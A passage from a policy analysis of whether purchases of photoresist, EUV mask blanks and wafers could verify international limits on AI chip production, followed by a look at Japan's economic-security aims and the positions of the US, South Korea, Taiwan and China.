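An agreement that covered only EUV materials would also leave out chips made with DUV. Sastry and colleagues count 7 nm chips, which don't require EUV, as high-end. Limiting DUV materials as well would cover many more fabs and products, and would require cooperation from China, the countries with EUV fabs, and every country where Japanese companies make resist.

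### Counting materials to verify what fabs produce

Inspectors can also use purchases of materials to check a fab's declared output. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how this could work for AI chips. Inspectors might catch a declared fab under-reporting its output because it bought more material than its declared production required, and they might detect a secret fab from unexplained sales in suppliers' books. Baker would combine these checks with instruments on the machines, monitoring of what leaves the site, and short-notice inspections. He presents the scheme as an illustration of what is possible rather than a policy suggestion.

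Control would be easier because few companies are involved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 fabs. Three companies supply most EUV resist, and two supply nearly all EUV blanks. Their customers are few and well known, so a new one would stand out. The suppliers' sales records are therefore a good place to look for a secret fab, which would have to buy or make every EUV material it needs.

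Diversion inside a declared fab would be much harder to detect, because the quantities are tiny. A fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV layers per wafer and 2 ml of resist per layer, uses 4,000 litres of EUV resist a month. To secretly make 10,000 AI processors with two 800 mm² dies each, it would need 20,000 working dies. A wafer has room for about 60 such dies, so if half of them work, the fab would need about 670 extra wafers. These would take 27 litres of resist, less than 1% of one month's supply.

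A fab could easily hide 27 litres of photoresist. Most of the liquid flies off the spinning wafer, engineers discard bottles that fail a test, and a small improvement in the coating recipe could save more than 27 litres. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 processors. One wafer could yield more than 16 chips of that size, so inspectors have to track the chips themselves to catch violations on this scale.

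Adding more materials to the register would make it harder to run, since some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to an OECD estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Trade statistics would be of limited help because customs officials record EUV resist together with every other photoresist, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research that used trade data to find hidden supply chains for AI hardware.

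Silicon wafers would be a better measure of total output than resist, because every chip starts on a wafer and inspectors can count them. Their main weakness is that fabs use the same size of wafer for many kinds of chip, so wafer deliveries would show that a fab had made more than it declared, but not whether the extra chips were for AI.

### Illustration 2: what blank purchases reveal

A blank is easier to trace than a litre of resist, since it could carry a serial number and a fab needs relatively few. But a mask prints many wafers, so the number of blanks a fab buys says little about how many chips it makes. The blanks needed in a year are roughly

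B = D · E · max(c, W / n)

where D is the number of new designs, E the number of EUV masks per design, c the smallest number of copies the fab keeps of each mask, W the wafers printed per design, and n the wafers a mask can print before it wears out. Assume that each design needs 20 EUV masks, the fab keeps at least two copies of each, and a mask lasts for 100,000 wafers. (The last figure is purely illustrative.)

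| | Fab A | Fab B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New designs | 10 | 1 |
| Wafers per design | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| Total wafers | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Copies of each mask | 2 | 4 |
| EUV blanks bought | 400 | 80 |

Fab B makes four times as many wafers as Fab A but buys a fifth as many mask blanks. An inspector who judged output by blank purchases would therefore focus on Fab A, the smaller producer. Fab B also looks more like a maker of AI processors, which are produced in large numbers from a few designs.

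Records of blank purchases would be just as poor at revealing under-reported production. Fab A's masks can each print 200,000 wafers of their design, so the fab could print far more wafers than it declared without buying another blank. Its scanners would reach full capacity before the masks needed replacing.

Counting blanks could help detect an undeclared design. A secret chip would need its own set of about 20 EUV masks, and inspectors could ask the fab to account for every blank it had received, whether as a mask, an unused plate or scrap. These checks would support a rule, mentioned by Barnett and colleagues, that fabs may make only authorised designs. For example, an agreement might allow AI chips only if they have built-in limits on their use.

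A fab could still evade the check by using blanks it stockpiled before the agreement, since blanks keep for years. Inspectors would also have to confirm that each mask carried the pattern its owner declared, and chip designers guard those patterns closely.

### What Japan wants from its position

In December 2020, a policy group in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party set out two aims for economic security. The first, "strategic autonomy", means reducing Japan's dependence on supplies that another country might withhold. The second, "strategic indispensability", means making products that other countries can't do without. A country that relies on Japanese photoresist, for example, has a reason to stay on good terms with Japan.

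The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 put part of this programme into law. It helps companies secure supplies of critical goods, including semiconductors, and covers infrastructure, research into important technologies and patent secrecy. The Act mostly supports domestic production. The government's power to stop exports comes from an older law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which Japan used against South Korea in 2019.

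Being indispensable is most useful to Japan while it keeps supplying its customers, because they look harder for a replacement each time it withholds a material, as South Korea did with hydrogen fluoride. The doctrine of indispensability therefore gives Japan a reason to keep selling and to save a cutoff for a serious crisis. It gives Japan less reason to hand control of these materials to an international body, since other governments would then have a say in when to cut off supply.

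Japan's subsidies also give it a reason to oppose limits on advanced chips. The state has paid for resist research, bought JSR, and agreed to help finance JSR's sale to Mitsui Chemicals. This money pays off only if the companies keep selling in large volumes. Japan also supports Rapidus, a new company in Hokkaido that plans to make 2 nm chips, and a limit on advanced chips could stop it before it is established.

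A production limit would reduce the number of resist bottles and blanks the suppliers sold, although they might recover some of the lost revenue by raising prices. A register would worry them because their order books show which chipmaker is preparing which process, and their customers would not want an international inspector or a rival's government to see that.

Still, Japan could provide much of the information without a new institution. METI could ask exporters for delivery figures when they apply for licences, and share totals with other governments. Japan might accept this more readily than quotas, especially if it had a say in running the system. Scher and colleagues start with only the United States and China on their executive council, but would admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which gives Japan a good claim to a seat.

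### Washington, Seoul, Taipei and Beijing

The United States has so far tried to deny technology to China, mainly by restricting AI chips and the tools to make them. CSIS (2025) describes Washington as "firmly focused on retaining control" over chokepoint technologies and traces this policy through new rules in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. A Japanese ban on selling DUV resist to China would fit this policy well. But Intel's fabs and TSMC's American plant use Japanese materials, so Washington also has an interest in keeping Japan from using exports as a general bargaining tool.

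Japan's 2019 export controls targeted South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix would suffer much of the harm from any limit on EUV materials, and a ban on DUV resist could hurt their fabs in China. South Korea would probably insist on guaranteed deliveries before joining a scheme that gave Japan more control over them.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so no limit on production or check on fabs would work without its participation. China would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same kind of arrangement could cover its fabs. Taiwan's government would have to weigh accepting one against the protection the island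 may gain from being the world's main source of AI chips.

China's response to Japan since late 2025 suggests that it would treat a resist ban as a hostile act and retaliate. It might see more merit in a limit that applied equally to the United States, since Chinese fabs are behind. Even then, an agreement enforced through EUV resist would be lopsided, because Japan could shut down American, Taiwanese or South Korean fabs by withholding it, but not Chinese ones. The other members would want comparable leverage over China, such as through DUV resist, and China would have little reason to give Japan that leverage during their dispute.
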